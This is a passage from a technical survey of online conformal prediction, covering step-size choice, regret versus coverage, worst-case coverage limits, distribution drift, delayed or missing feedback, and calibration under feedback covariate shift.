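Rolling coverage is a common check on such systems, but used alone it can favor a method with larger swings and less reliable individual sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the method on Australian electricity demand and on shuffled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Over a rolling window of 1,000 rounds, the constant step kept coverage closer to 90% than either a decaying step or the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. But when they estimated the coverage of each round's threshold on held-out data, coverage varied far more with the constant step than with the decaying one. After a chance run of misses, the constant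 step produces overly wide sets that are certain to contain the correct answer, which brings the average back up.

### Steps for stable and changing data

Shrinking the step over time removes the swings when the data are stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the steps never increase, the number of misses stays within $(B+\eta_1)/\eta_T$ of its target on every sequence. If the steps also have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, the threshold converges to the correct quantile on independent draws, provided that the quantile is unique. The infinite sum lets the threshold reach the quantile from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. Steps of $t^{-0.6}$ satisfy both conditions.

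The worst-case guarantee weakens. With scores between 0 and 1, the step at round 10,000 is about 0.004, and the bound allows 502 excess misses (5 points of coverage) instead of 21.

The decaying schedule also makes the method slow to react. Suppose a strike raises the threshold that the company needs from 6 hours to 15. With a constant step of one hour, ten misses in a row raise the threshold to 15 hours. With the decaying schedule, a miss at the 10,000th parcel raises it by only 4.3 minutes, and the same correction takes about 126 misses. The company may raise the step again when it suspects a shift, but it then needs a way to detect shifts. Long-run coverage still converges if the company does this rarely and the steps do not shrink too fast between resets.

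*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents a method that chooses the step size automatically. It runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference side by side, each with its own step size, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. In every round it also returns a little weight to all the copies, so that one with a large step size can take over quickly after a long calm period. An earlier scheme by Zaffran and colleagues (2022) gives old and recent performance similar importance, so it can react slowly to an abrupt change. The newer method has a guarantee for every time interval of a chosen length, and its local coverage error depends on how fast the ideal error rate moves within that interval.

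Adjusting the threshold does not improve the model, so an outdated model still needs wide intervals. In *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026) compared four sequential methods on synthetic and real streams. Updating the regression model as well as the threshold gave a substantially better trade-off between coverage and width under drift. Threshold updates of the kind described here needed little computation, but their coverage could deteriorate after abrupt changes.

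### Why low regret does not imply coverage

The guarantee for the automatic choice of step concerns online-learning regret, which differs from training-conditional regret. Online-learning regret is the total loss of the thresholds used minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. The loss here is the pinball loss, which is $1-\alpha$ for each unit the threshold is below the score and $\alpha$ for each unit it is above. At $\alpha=0.1$, a shortfall adds nine times as much loss as an excess of the same size, and the threshold with the lowest expected loss is the 90% quantile of the scores. Adaptive conformal inference is gradient descent on this loss.

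Online learning has many algorithms with low regret, but low regret does not guarantee coverage, and coverage does not guarantee low regret, as Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) give a short version of one of that paper's examples in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*. Suppose every score equals $S$ and the threshold in round $t$ is $S+1/\sqrt t$. The threshold covers every score, so coverage is 100% instead of 90%. But the excess loss in round $t$ is only $0.1/\sqrt t$, which adds up to at most 20 after 10,000 rounds, and the average regret goes to zero.

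Coverage can also fail completely in the other direction. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example with a 50% coverage target, in which the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1 and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every threshold is 0.1 below its score, so coverage is zero. Yet the average loss is 0.05, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed threshold. The regret is negative because the thresholds follow the scores up and down, which no fixed threshold can do.

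Ramalingam and colleagues also show that low regret does imply coverage if the scores are independent draws from one sufficiently smooth distribution and the threshold does not depend on the current input. For arbitrary sequences they use swap regret, which groups rounds by threshold and compares each threshold with the best replacement for its group. Under similar smoothness conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to the right coverage within each group. Low swap regret therefore rules out the nine-and-one scheme, whose coverage is 0% in one group and 100% in the other.

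Liu and colleagues find a simpler form of regret that implies ordinary long-run coverage. They replace each loss by its tangent line at the threshold used, $b_t$. The slope $g_t$ of that line is $\alpha$ after a hit and $-(1-\alpha)$ after a miss, and the linearized regret against a fixed threshold $u$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\,(b_t-u)=\sum_{t=1}^T g_tb_t-u\sum_{t=1}^T g_t.$$

The last sum is the number of hits minus its target. If it is large, some distant $u$ makes the linearized regret large too, so an algorithm that limits this regret for every $u$ also limits the coverage error. For an existing algorithm without a step size, the argument gives a coverage error of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, even if the scores grow like a power of $t$. The paper's own method, which treats hits and misses as the returns of two stocks, needs no step size either. The result still concerns only long-run coverage,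 which trivial sets can also achieve.

### The least cost of a worst-case guarantee

A user rarely knows in advance whether the data will be stable. An ideal method would maintain its long-run coverage guarantee on every sequence and also have close to 90% coverage in each round if the data are independent draws from one distribution. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how far these two goals conflict.

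They require the number of misses to satisfy

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha T\right|\ \le\ \kappa\,T^{1-\beta}$$

for every $T$ and every sequence, so the error in long-run coverage must shrink like $T^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the limit is a constant, such as the 21 above. At $\beta=1/2$ it grows like $\sqrt T$, and at $\beta=0$ it demands almost nothing.

On independent data, they compare a method with an exactly calibrated one and count the rounds in which only one of the two sets contains the outcome. If both use thresholds on the same score, the expected count equals the training-conditional regret. For the best possible method, the largest such count over all distributions with continuous scores is of order

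$$T^{\max(1/2,\ \beta)}.$$

The $1/2$ comes from having to learn the threshold, and it remains even without a worst-case constraint. Split conformal prediction, recomputed each round from all past scores, has an average coverage gap of about $0.24/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ at $\alpha=0.1$. These gaps add up to about 48 over 10,000 rounds. No method can make the total grow more slowly than order $\sqrt T$ for all distributions.

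The $\beta$ comes from chance, and knowing the distribution does not remove it. At $\alpha=0.1$, an exactly calibrated method averages 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.1\times0.9}=30$. At round 10,000, its count would differ from that average by more than the limit of 21 nearly half the time. After a million rounds the standard deviation is 300, and the count would be outside the same limit about 94% of the time. So a method that never breaks the limit has to depart from exact calibration repeatedly.

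Dividing the $T$ rounds into blocks shows how often the two methods must disagree. The constrained method's miss count, relative to its target, can change by at most the width of the permitted band, which is of order $T^{1-\beta}$. Each block is chosen to be long enough that the exact method's count typically moves by twice that width, so the two methods must disagree, on average, on at least order $T^{1-\beta}$ rounds per block. Chance movements grow with the square root of a block's length, so the blocks need a length of order $T^{2-2\beta}$, and about $T^{2\beta-1}$ of them fit into $T$ rounds. The total number of disagreements is therefore at least of order $T^\beta$. For $\beta$ below $1/2$, the band grows faster than the chance movements, no block of the required length fits, and the constraint adds nothing to the rate.

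Gui and colleagues reach this optimal rate with a small change to split conformal prediction. The method returns the ordinary set unless a miss would push the count of misses too high, in which case it returns every answer, or a hit would leave the count too low, in which case it returns the empty set. The two cases cannot occur together when $\kappa\ge1/2$. Calibration still uses all past scores, including those from rounds where the method was forced to override the ordinary set. For $\beta<1/2$, if one truncates an exactly calibrated method, the expected number of forced rounds is finite even when the method runs forever.

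Adaptive conformal inference can satisfy the same constraint with steps $\eta_t$ proportional to $t^{-(1-\beta)}$, but its total departure from the right threshold is larger. Its threshold moves after every outcome, even when it is already correct, and fluctuates around the right value by an amount of order $\sqrt{\eta_t}$. If the score density is bounded above and away from zero, these fluctuations add up to a departure of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. The table compares the growth rates, leaving out constant factors.

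| $\beta$ | Permitted error in the number of misses | Least possible departure | Departure of adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.625}$ |
| 0.5 | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.75}$ |
| 0.75 | $T^{0.25}$ | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.875}$ |
| 1 | constant | $T$ | $T$ |

In the last row the rates agree, but the constants can be very different. With a limit of 21 misses, a random-walk approximation gives a loss from truncation of about 0.002 per round, or roughly 2,100 after a million rounds. Learning the threshold adds about 480. Adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.05 and evenly spread scores has an average gap of about 3.8 points, which adds up to 38,000 over the same number of rounds.

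Simulations match the theory for smaller $\beta$. Gui and colleagues ran both methods 500 times, for 250,000 rounds each time, under the same limits and with $\beta$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Adaptive conformal inference accumulated more disagreement in all three settings, although it started at the correct threshold.

Much of the penalty comes from limiting the number of misses on both sides. A hospital would worry much more about too many misses than too few. If the two limits differ, the looser one determines the rate, so tightly capping only the excess misses leaves the optimal rate at $\sqrt T$.

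Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies the strictest cap of this kind, under which the number of misses may never exceed $\alpha t$ at any round $t$. With $\alpha=0.1$, such a cap makes sense if each miss needs an immediate repair and one more repair becomes available every ten rounds. The first nine sets must then contain every possible answer. Liu measures the extra total set size compared with the best method that has no cap, assuming independent data and some regularity in how size depends on coverage. The smallest achievable extra size grows like $\log T$ if only the expected total at a final round $T$, known in advance, counts. It grows like $T^{1/3}$ if the expected total must be low at every round, and like $\sqrt T$ for the worst total along the way. Some extra size is unavoidable even if the method knows the distribution perfectly,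 but it grows slowly because unused misses from earlier rounds allow smaller sets later.

### Coverage at each moment under drift

The results on truncation assume that the well-behaved data come from one unchanging distribution. Liang and colleagues allow the distribution to change, either abruptly at unknown times or gradually, but still assume that the data are independent. The main version of their method also assumes that the score functions come from separate training data and that the scores have continuous distributions.

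Their algorithm, DriftOCP, works in periods of 3, 9, 27, ... observations and sets each period's threshold from the scores in the previous one. After each outcome, it checks every stretch of the current period ending with that outcome. If the miss rate in any stretch differs from $\alpha$ by more than chance would explain, the algorithm restarts with a period of three. It does not require the number or size of the changes in advance.

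With $N$ abrupt changes in $T$ rounds, the training-conditional regret is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, this expression is 100 with no changes and about 224 with four. Four evenly spaced changes create five segments of 2,000 rounds, and learning a new threshold in each contributes about $\sqrt{2{,}000}\approx45$, for a total of about 224.

For gradual drift the order is

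$$\sqrt T+V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between the score distributions of successive rounds. If the distribution drifts by 0.001 in every round, $V$ is $0.001\,T$ and the second term is $0.1\,T$. The average gap per round then does not shrink, however long the system runs.

As with fixed weights under slow drift, using more scores reduces noise but brings in outdated ones. A threshold based on the latest $n$ scores has a sampling error of about $24/\sqrt n$ percentage points. The scores are on average $n/2$ rounds old, so drift can add as much as $n/20$ points. The sum of these two terms is smallest, at nearly 6 points, when $n$ is about 39.

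Liang and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors for any method that sets its threshold from past scores. Because the constants are large, the rates are a poor guide to performance over short periods. With the theorem's detection threshold, in a period beginning around round 10,000, the algorithm would restart only after about 7,500 misses in a row. A practical system would need a more sensitive test, which the stated theorem does not cover.

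A second version of the algorithm trains both the model and the scores on the stream itself. It also assumes that replacing one of $m$ training examples changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by $m$, and that the distribution of outcomes given the input has no sharp jumps. The rates have the same form, but use total variation distances between the data distributions instead of distances between scores.

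DriftOCP does not guarantee a limit on misses when the data are dependent or chosen by an opponent. Truncated split conformal prediction does, but it handles drift badly because its ordinary sets use all past scores. Suppose a shift raises the miss rate of those sets to 50% and the limit on misses is constant. Once the count reaches the limit, the method can use its ordinary sets in only about 20% of rounds and must return every possible answer in the other 80%, until new scores outweigh the old ones. Long-run coverage would be 90%, but most of the sets would be useless.

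Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep prediction sets informative and coverage accurate at each moment under drift, while still meeting a worst-case limit. For coverage alone, truncating DriftOCP's sets looks promising. The argument for truncation relies on an exactly calibrated method having independent misses with probability $\alpha$. When the data are independent but drifting, a method that knows each round's distribution also has such misses. Truncation should then at most double DriftOCP's regret and add the same term due to chance as before.

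Set size is the harder part. Liu's rates are for data without drift, and no comparable result establishes how small the sets can be when a method must adapt to a changing distribution and keep a worst-case guarantee. The right target is also unclear when observations are dependent as well as drifting, as in most real streams. The regret bounds for drift do not apply to such data, and the long-run bound still permits empty and all-inclusive sets.

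## Working with late, selective or missing outcomes

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether the set contained the true answer. An organisation that could check every answer might not need the model. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* gives the example of a mail sorting centre that uses a model to read postcodes. If a person also read every postcode, the centre could use that person's readings instead. Some outcomes arrive late, as when a parcel takes days to reach its destination. Others are observed only after certain decisions. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Some outcomes never arrive, such as the true diagnosis of a patient who goes home and does not return.

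### Late outcomes

Delays require only a small change to the threshold update. When an outcome arrives, the company applies the correction for the prediction it belongs to, however old that prediction is. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that scores lie between 0 and $B$, and that no outcome arrives more than $d$ rounds late. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the average loss over $T$ rounds then differs from its target by at most

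$$\frac{B}{\eta T}+\frac{d+1}{T},$$

for any data and any pattern of delays.

The proof uses an imagined second threshold that already includes the corrections still to come. At most $d$ corrections are outstanding and each is at most $\eta$ in size, so the two thresholds differ by at most $d\eta$. If the imagined threshold is more than $d\eta$ above $B$, the real one is also above $B$, so the set contains every answer and the imagined threshold falls. A similar argument limits how low it can go. The proof for immediate outcomes then applies to the imagined threshold.

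Without delays, the delivery company's number of misses can differ from its target by at most 21. If outcomes arrive up to 200 parcels late, that limit rises to 221. After 10,000 parcels, the miss rate can therefore be off by up to 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.21. If every outcome arrives within two days and the company ships a steady number of parcels, the delay adds at most about 2 points after 100 days, regardless of how many parcels it ships.

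El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts with a fixed delay. For hourly forecasts of the temperature 24 hours ahead, their method updates each forecast's error level using the result of the forecast made 24 hours earlier. This splits the series into 24 interleaved sequences, one for each hour of the day, and runs ordinary adaptive conformal inference on each, but the possible errors add up. With the company's ratio of maximum score to step size, each sequence could be up to 21 misses off target, or 504 in total, while a single shared threshold could be off by at most 44. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also gives a guarantee with constants that grow in proportion to the longest delay.

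These bounds do not show whether old feedback is still useful for the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-hour delay matters a lot if the correlation between errors disappears within three hours, but much less if it lasts for days. In their simulations, this ratio predicted interval quality well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when the persistence was in the variance of the errors or in a hidden state.

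Late outcomes can also distort measured coverage. Suppose 100 parcels leave together, each with a prediction interval of 34 to 46 hours. Ninety arrive within the interval and ten take longer. At hour 46, coverage among the completed deliveries is 100%. The company should count the other ten as misses as soon as the interval ends, even though it does not yet know their delivery times. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) extends a monitoring guarantee to late labels only if the delays are independent of the misses, which fails here because the parcels with the longest delays are the misses.

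An organisation cannot always follow up every prediction. A clinic, for example, may have only $K$ follow-up places, with each patient occupying one until the outcome is known. Wang and Simeone choose at random which predictions to follow and for how long, then divide each correction by the probability of observing the outcome. Ignoring constants, the error in the expected long-run loss shrinks like $(d/T)^{K/(K+1)}$, where $d$ is the maximum delay and $T$ is the total number of rounds. With $d = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this expression is 0.10 for one place, 0.022 for five and 0.01 with no limit, so a few randomly allocated places give most of the benefit of unlimited follow-up.

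### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Suppose software gives a doctor a short list of possible diagnoses, and the doctor tests for each one. If the true diagnosis is on the list, a test confirms it. Otherwise, the doctor learns only that it is not on the list. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback, meaning that the true label becomes known only if it is in the prediction set.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method for this setting in which an adversary may choose each new case in response to earlier predictions. Each round, the method draws a threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring those that have done well so far. After a hit, the true label's score is known and determines which other thresholds would also have hit. After a miss, it follows that every lower threshold would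 have missed too, but there is no information about the higher ones.

To fill this gap, the method uses importance weighting. Suppose the thresholds that would have covered the true label have a combined probability of 0.25 of being chosen. The method observes their success in only a quarter of such rounds, so it multiplies the reward by four to make the average correct. After a miss, it treats the higher thresholds as misses too, and adds a small bonus that is larger for thresholds it rarely tries. The bonus keeps it from dropping large sets after a few unlucky rounds.

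The paper presents its main theorem as a guarantee of long-run coverage, but the theorem does not limit the miss rate. It bounds the excess miss rate by the average regret plus a remainder. If $m$ is the miss rate, one part of that remainder is

$$\alpha m\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}-\frac{1-m}{m}\right)=m-\alpha,$$

which is the excess miss rate itself. The inequality therefore permits any value of $m$. Yang, Kim and Park check only empirically that this part shrinks over time.

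Their regret bound implies a weaker guarantee. A threshold that returns every label never misses. Under their loss function, each miss adds $(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)$ to the regret relative to that threshold, apart from a small term for set size. Low regret therefore pushes the miss rate towards zero rather than $\alpha$, but slowly. With 200 thresholds and a target of 15%, the main term of the bound still allows a miss rate of about 60% after 50,000 rounds and takes about 800,000 rounds to fall to 15%.

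In experiments the method did much better than this, but it did not always reach its target. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a target of 15%, the miss rate was 17.3% with stable scores and 20.0% when the researchers changed the score function every 10,000 rounds. The sets averaged 30 and 39 labels, respectively. A simpler version that ignored what each round revealed about the other thresholds missed 21.4% and 22.8%. On the wing-noise data, with a target of 10%, the main method missed 5.4% without a shift and 7.2% with one, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

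An earlier method by Ge and colleagues (2025) has a guarantee for semi-bandit feedback, but only for independent draws from one distribution. Unseen labels do little harm in that case, because one can start with sets that contain every label and lower the threshold gradually. A missed label's score must lie above the current threshold, which is enough information to estimate any quantile below it. If the scores later shift upwards, the right threshold may lie above the current one, where the method no longer observes exact scores. The method's miss rate stayed below its target throughout the stable ImageNet test, but the method failed to adapt when the scores were changing.

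Neither method is strictly necessary for coverage alone. Adaptive conformal inference requires only whether each set contained the true label, which semi-bandit feedback always reveals, so its long-run bound holds unchanged. Yang, Kim and Park did not include adaptive conformal inference in their comparison. The true labels revealed when a set contains them can help make the sets smaller or improve the model.

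A rejected loan application is a harder case, because it does not even reveal a miss. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a setting in which no prediction ever receives feedback. In each round, the system either returns a prediction set or asks an expert for the label. Their algorithm asks at random with probability $T^{-1/3}$ and uses the answers to compare $M$ candidate thresholds. For any $\beta$ that the user picks, expected coverage is at least

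$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, this takes about 10,000 labels, and the subtracted term is 4.7 percentage points. With 8,000 rounds, it takes only 400 labels, but the term rises to 23.6 points. Every query counts as a miss in the guarantee, which holds only if the data stream does not react to the system's choices.

Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm on sorting prompts for a language model into one safe class and 13 classes of risk. They trained the classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on versions rewritten to evade detection. With $\beta=0.75$, 64 thresholds and labels for about 5% of the rewritten prompts, coverage was 72.1% and the prediction sets contained three of the 14 classes on average. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but it received the label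 after every prediction.

A lender can obtain missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and its prediction intervals for the amount repaid miss the actual amount for 8% of them. The intervals would miss for 30% of the other 200, so the true miss rate across all applicants is 12.4%. If the lender approves ten of the 200 at random and counts each of them 20 times, its estimate of the overall miss rate is correct on average, with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points from sampling only ten. If it never approves such applicants, it cannot learn how they would have repaid by reweighting its existing borrowers, unless it assumes that they resemble borrowers it did approve.

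### Calibrating on the model's own labels

If no outcomes arrive at all, the model's predictions can stand in for them. Pseudo-calibration runs the model on new, unlabelled inputs, treats each predicted label as true, and computes the threshold in the usual way. For classifiers, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* proves that

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-L_{\text{old}}-\kappa W.$$

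Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the model's average loss on the old data. The loss on an example depends on its margin, the amount by which the model's raw output for the true label exceeds its largest raw output for any other label. The loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, and falls steadily to 0 as the margin rises to 1. $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance the inputs of each class would have to move to turn their old distribution into the new one. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. With $L_{\text{old}}=0.05$, $W=0.03$ and $\kappa=2$, a target of 90% gives a guarantee of 79%.

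The theorem assumes that label frequencies stay the same. It also requires a bound on $W$, which the user has to justify from knowledge of the shift, such as the physical limits of a sensor. Unlabelled inputs alone do not show how far each class has moved.

Pseudo-calibration tends to set the threshold too low. The predicted label is the one with the lowest score, so the true label's score is the same or higher. With the paper's score, each set contains at most one label (barring ties), so coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. At a target of 80%, the sets contain about 0.8 labels on average, however large the shift.

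A second version replaces the predicted label with a random one when the model is uncertain. It uses the old labelled data to decide what counts as uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, so the threshold rises. Coverage is at least as high as with predicted labels alone, but it may still fall below the target. The table shows coverage for images with different amounts of added noise, at a target of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

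| Images and noise level | Old threshold | Predicted labels | Partly random labels | True new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0% (5.0) | 26.4% (0.8) | 86.1% (24.6) | 79.7% (17.1) |

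On CIFAR-100 with little noise, using predicted labels was much worse than keeping the old threshold. The partly random labels raised coverage well above the target and made the prediction sets more than twice as large as necessary. On very noisy digits, the same method's coverage was 27 points below the target. Without true labels, a user could not tell which of these cases applied.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

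Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 unlabelled scans from a new site, of which 100 show a clear lesion, 100 show a faint shadow and 800 show neither. The score for the answer "ill" is at most 0.3 on the scans with lesions and 0.8 on those with shadows.

In one possible world, the new scanner causes the shadows, and only the patients with lesions are ill. In another, the shadows are an early stage of the disease, so the patients with shadows are ill too. The remaining 800 patients are healthy in both worlds. The hospital wants its prediction sets to include "ill" for at least 90% of ill patients.

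In the first world, a threshold of 0.3 is enough. In the second, 200 patients are ill and the sets may miss at most 20 of them, so "ill" must appear in the sets of at least 80 patients with shadows. But the scans are the same in both worlds, so a method without labels returns the same sets in both, however many unlabelled scans it has. If it meets that limit in the second world, it unnecessarily includes "ill" in the sets of at least 80 patients in the first.

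Han and colleagues use this construction to prove that unlabelled data do not in general determine the thresholds the classes need. The result also covers methods that choose sets at random, but it assumes that both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change in any way.

An assumption can rule out one of the worlds. Covariate shift assumes that patients with shadows are as likely to be ill as they were in the old labelled data, while label shift assumes that ill patients have shadows as often as before. New labels can also rule out a world. If these two worlds were the only possibilities, one reliable diagnosis of a patient with a shadow would be enough.

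Methods that use no new labels can work on particular shifts. When Han and colleagues moved a classifier from clip art to photographs, computing a separate threshold for each class from the old labels raised coverage in the worst class from 19.2% to 86.4% and the average set size from 1.6 to 3.3 labels. The same method left coverage in the worst class near zero when they moved a model that recognises human actions to data from a different sensor. No one could have told in advance from the old thresholds alone which result to expect.

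### What a small set of new labels can guarantee

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train an audit model on part of a random sample of labelled deployment cases and calibrate on the rest. The audit model predicts whether the old model's answer is correct. In a two-class problem, if the old model answers "ill" and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for "ill" and 30% for "healthy". They then compute the calibration scores from these probabilities.

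If later cases come from the same population as the labelled sample, the resulting sets have the usual marginal guarantee, regardless of the shift or the quality of the audit model. The guarantee comes entirely from calibrating on new labels, so it would hold without an audit model, but the audit model can improve coverage in cases where the old model is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tested this on tumour images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the old model's training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, all the methods they compared reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary calibration covered the difficult images much less often, while the audited versions covered them better with sets of similar average size.

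Another version of the method guarantees coverage separately for cases that the audit model classifies as reliable and unreliable. The guarantee is weaker for cases that are truly unreliable, because the audit model misclassifies some of them. Their coverage can fall below the target by up to $1+\alpha$ times the share of all cases that are misclassified, divided by the share that are truly unreliable. If 5% of all cases are misclassified and 20% are truly unreliable, coverage among the truly unreliable cases could be as much as 27.5 points below a 90% target.

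The number of labels needed depends on the guarantee. Marginal coverage of 90% requires nine calibration labels, the minimum for a finite threshold, plus any labels needed to train the audit model. Han and colleagues require at least 90% coverage in every class simultaneously, with 95% confidence. With two classes, their procedure needs at least 42 labels per class. With 60 classes, it needs at least 74 per class, or 4,440 in total. If only 10% of patients are ill, a random sample must contain about 420 patients to include 42 ill ones on average, and more to be likely to include that many.

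These are the smallest numbers that allow finite thresholds, and the sets may still be large. On the 60-class problem, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration on the same new labels, and 149 labels per class gave sets 2.25 times as large. To bring the thresholds within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values, the total number of labels must grow like $K\log K/\varepsilon^2$ for $K$ classes. Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case.

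Choosing cases better could reduce the labelling effort, but how far is an open question. Labelling only the cases that look difficult would bias the estimated miss rate. Suppose an audit model flags 10% of cases as difficult, and the prediction sets miss 60% of those and 4.4% of the others, for an overall miss rate of 10%. A hospital that labelled only flagged cases would estimate the rate at 60%. Labelling 200 cases drawn at random from all cases gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Drawing 42 at random from the flagged cases and 158 from the rest, then weighting each group by its true share, reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. With the same split, the hospital could match the precision of the simple random sample using about 122 labels.

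Weighted conformal prediction keeps its finite-sample guarantee if the probability of labelling a case is fixed in advance and depends only on the case's inputs, because the inverse of that probability is then a known likelihood-ratio weight (up to a constant). Adjusting these probabilities as labels arrive might reduce the number of labels needed further. Skalse and colleagues prove that this cannot improve their guarantees in the worst case, but it may help when the data have some structure. The lower bound of Han and colleagues does not cover such adaptive choices. Adaptive labelling also makes calibration harder, because each new labelled case depends on the earlier ones, and weights based on independent sampling no longer guarantee coverage.

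## Controlling a policy that collects its own data

A system that chooses which cases to label based on earlier results shapes its own data to a mild degree. In protein design, such choices are the purpose of the work, since a laboratory makes the new proteins that score highly under a model trained on its past measurements. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) called this problem feedback covariate shift, because the distribution of new inputs depends on data the laboratory has already observed.

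Reweighting still works here, with one change. Suppose the laboratory has measured 100 proteins drawn independently from a distribution $p$. For each candidate answer for the new protein, the weight of case $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde p(x_i;\,z_{-i})}{p(x_i)},$$

where $\tilde p(x;D)$ is the probability that the laboratory designs $x$ after training on the data $D$, and $z_{-i}$ contains every case except $i$, including the new one. The numerator is therefore the probability that the laboratory would have designed protein $i$ if it had trained on the new protein in its place. Computing the weights takes about 100 training runs for each candidate answer.

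The laboratory can avoid these runs by training the design model on separate data. The calibration data then do not affect the new distribution, so ordinary likelihood ratios are enough. But the dependence returns in later rounds if the calibration results influence which proteins the laboratory makes next.

### Weights for any joint distribution

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the argument to any number of rounds and any form of dependence. Let $f$ be the joint density of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case. As in the earlier proofs, imagine seeing all $n+1$ cases without their order. Let $F_i$ be the sum of $f$ over all the orderings that put $z_i$ last. The probability that $z_i$ is the new case is

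$$p_i=\frac{F_i}{F_1+F_2+\dots+F_{n+1}},$$

so the denominator covers every possible ordering. If the threshold is the quantile of the scores with these weights, and the new score counts as infinite, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for every $f$. Exchangeability makes all the orderings equally likely, so the weights become equal.

For example, suppose a laboratory picks design A or B with equal probability for its first measurement, then repeats that design with probability 0.9 if the result was good and 0.2 if it was poor. The two measurements are "A, good" and "B, poor", in unknown order. The laboratory would switch designs with probability 0.1 if A came first and 0.8 if B came first. The probabilities of the results are the same in both orders and cancel. The second measurement was therefore B with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.8)=1/9$ and A with probability 8/9.

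The laboratory can compute these weights from its own rule, without knowing anything about the chemistry. For a general $f$, the user would have to know the whole joint density, so the theorem does not contradict the impossibility results for unknown shifts. The theorem is most useful when the system itself causes the shift.

The other obstacle is computation, because the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of cases. Eleven cases have about 40 million orderings, and 100 have more than $10^{157}$. For each ordering, the user must also work out which rule the laboratory would have learned if the data had arrived in that order. The paper derives tractable versions of the method for feedback over several rounds. These maintained coverage in simulated protein design and active learning where existing methods did not.

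### Why valid sets do not justify choosing a policy

A policy gives the probability of each action in each context. The weights above provide valid prediction sets for the actions of a fixed policy, but computing such sets for many candidate policies and deploying the one that looks best loses the guarantee.

Suppose a laboratory takes one protein from each of 20 candidate policies and computes a lower bound on its activity that is correct with probability 90%. If the errors are independent, at least one bound is too high with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Picking the policy with the highest bound favours bounds that are too high. Picking the policy with the lowest estimated risk similarly favours estimates that are too low. If all 20 policies cause harm in 12% of cases and the laboratory estimates each rate from 100 independent cases, the lowest estimate averages about 6%.

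Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if each estimate is unbiased. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that selection makes the deployed policy depend on the calibration data, and that weights for a fixed policy do not account for this dependence. The laboratory could set aside more data to check the selected policy, but it would then have less for training and calibration. If the policy fails the check, the laboratory still has no better policy to deploy than its old one.

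### Clipping an optimized policy

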